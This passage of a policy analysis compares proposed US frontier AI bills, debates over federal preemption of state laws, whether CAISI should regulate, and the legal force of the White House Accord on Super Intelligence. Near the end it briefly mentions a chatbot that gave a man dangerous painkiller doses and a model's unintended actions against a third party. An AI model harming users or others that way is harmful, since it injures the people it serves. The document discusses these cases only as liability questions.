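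Other proposals soon followed, including a draft Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to senators asking for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described a plan to ban superintelligent AI permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

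In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a framework for future action, so they do not create a standard or a penalty.

By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revision with two new proposals and call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. The revised act still relies on verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the new version, although he and Trahan are still talking.

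Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This reverses the burden of proof in H.R. 9925, under which a developer could release a model unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. If the evidence were unclear, the developer could release the model under H.R. 9925 but probably not under the MONITOR Act.

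In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies, and the SAFE AI Act comes closest to doing this. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities.

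The SAFE AI draft is also the most ambitious on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face might have been able to use such a law against OpenAI, but the man with the damaged liver would probably still have to rely on ordinary tort law, because he was using the chatbot himself. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

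| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | If a model fails | Liability and state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | CAISI, with other agencies | Licensed verifiers | Attorneys general can go to court | Immunity for verifiers; overrides state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements; verifiers propose tests | Licensed verifiers | Public report; order to stop if the risk is imminent | Near-immunity for verifiers; overrides state laws on three subjects |
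| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standard | Verifiers | Government can block it | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act, December | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Verifiers | No approval, so no release | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government, including CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block it | Developers liable for unintended actions against third parties; stronger state laws remain |

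If these proposals lapse in January, their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control.

### Should a federal law replace state laws?

Congress had already rejected a much broader form of preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The June 2026 draft would have preempted only state laws on model development, and only for three years. H.R. 9925 was narrower in subject but had no end date. It would have displaced state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The Texas act, which is mostly about other harms, would largely have stayed in force.

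Supporters argue that companies need one set of rules, and complying with one framework rule is cheaper than complying with several. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored H.R. 9925, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

Opponents reply that Congress could replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". The timing in H.R. 9925 supports the opponents' concern. Its preemption clause has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California might therefore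 be unable to enforce its rule on frameworks for up to a year before a federal rule replaced it.

The wording might also have led to lawsuits. The bill bars state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could have argued that its obligations were not new, because SB 53 was already in force. The sponsors evidently meant the bill to bar those obligations too.

H.R. 9925's effect on injury claims is less certain than the June draft's. The bill preserves "generally applicable laws", which should include negligence law, but it does not mention common-law remedies. In *Riegel*, the medical device case, the Supreme Court treated common-law duties as state "requirements". After a catastrophe, a developer could try a similar argument against claims that it should have tested its model differently.

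### Should a standards office also regulate?

The June draft and the SAFE AI draft would give CAISI power over companies, while H.R. 9925 would give that power to a separate official.

The main arguments for a single office are expertise and speed. Few people can test an advanced model for biological or hacking risks, and a separate regulator would compete with CAISI to hire them. An office that runs its own tests can also update a rule soon after finding that a test no longer works. Separating testing from rulemaking can also leave good advice unused. The 1970 workplace safety act created a research institute, NIOSH, to recommend exposure limits, but only OSHA can make them binding, and many of NIOSH's recommendations have never become law.

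However, developers let CAISI examine unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If CAISI could block a release, an engineer who noticed something odd might have to consult a lawyer before telling CAISI. The SAFE AI draft would force companies to provide access, but inspectors may not know what to ask for. Government evaluators working inside a company would at least see more than those who wait for documents.

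Neutrality also matters in court, where judges might trust NIST's advice less if the same office brought cases based on it. CAISI also has the job of encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, which could make it reluctant to declare an American model unsafe. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974.

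A possible compromise is the arrangement for voting machines, in which NIST helps draft the guidelines and a separate commission adopts them. H.R. 9925 resembles this, but it does not require the Under Secretary to consult NIST or respond when NIST publishes a better test. A response deadline, like the 90 days in the toy law, would reduce the risk that the regulator ignores NIST.

### The White House Accord

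The White House chose voluntary commitments instead of legislation, and on September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

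The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework but not whether it meets a common minimum.

In early December it was unclear who would write the standards. If the companies write them, they may well just describe their current practices. CAISI could publish a draft and invite comments, but is unlikely to finish by the end of January. The White House task force could act faster, but it might keep the standards secret, as the administration did with its framework for testing hacking abilities. The phrase "internal controls" suggests rules about responsibilities and procedures, like those in ISO/IEC 42001, rather than a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

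Signing a voluntary commitment does not necessarily create a contract. A court would look for definite promises, an intention to be legally bound, and something given in return. Unless the Accord contains these, the government probably could not sue a company for missing the December deadline. It could still pressure the company through government contracts or public criticism.

Breaking a commitment might violate other laws. If a company told customers that it had an independent auditor when it did not, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could accuse it of deception. If a large developer included its commitments in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California law would require it to keep them.

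In a negligence case, an injured person could offer the Accord as evidence of what leading developers consider careful. Courts would probably give it about as much weight as a company's own policies. The evidence would be stronger if all six companies hired auditors and found the work affordable and useful. A seventh developer without an auditor would then be in a similar position to the tug owner who was held liable for not having radios.

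The auditors' reports could matter more than the Accord itself, because claimants in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents. If an auditor had warned the painkiller chatbot's developer that nobody was following up on reports of dangerous doses, and the developer had ignored the warning, the man could use the auditor's report to show the jury that the company knew about the problem.
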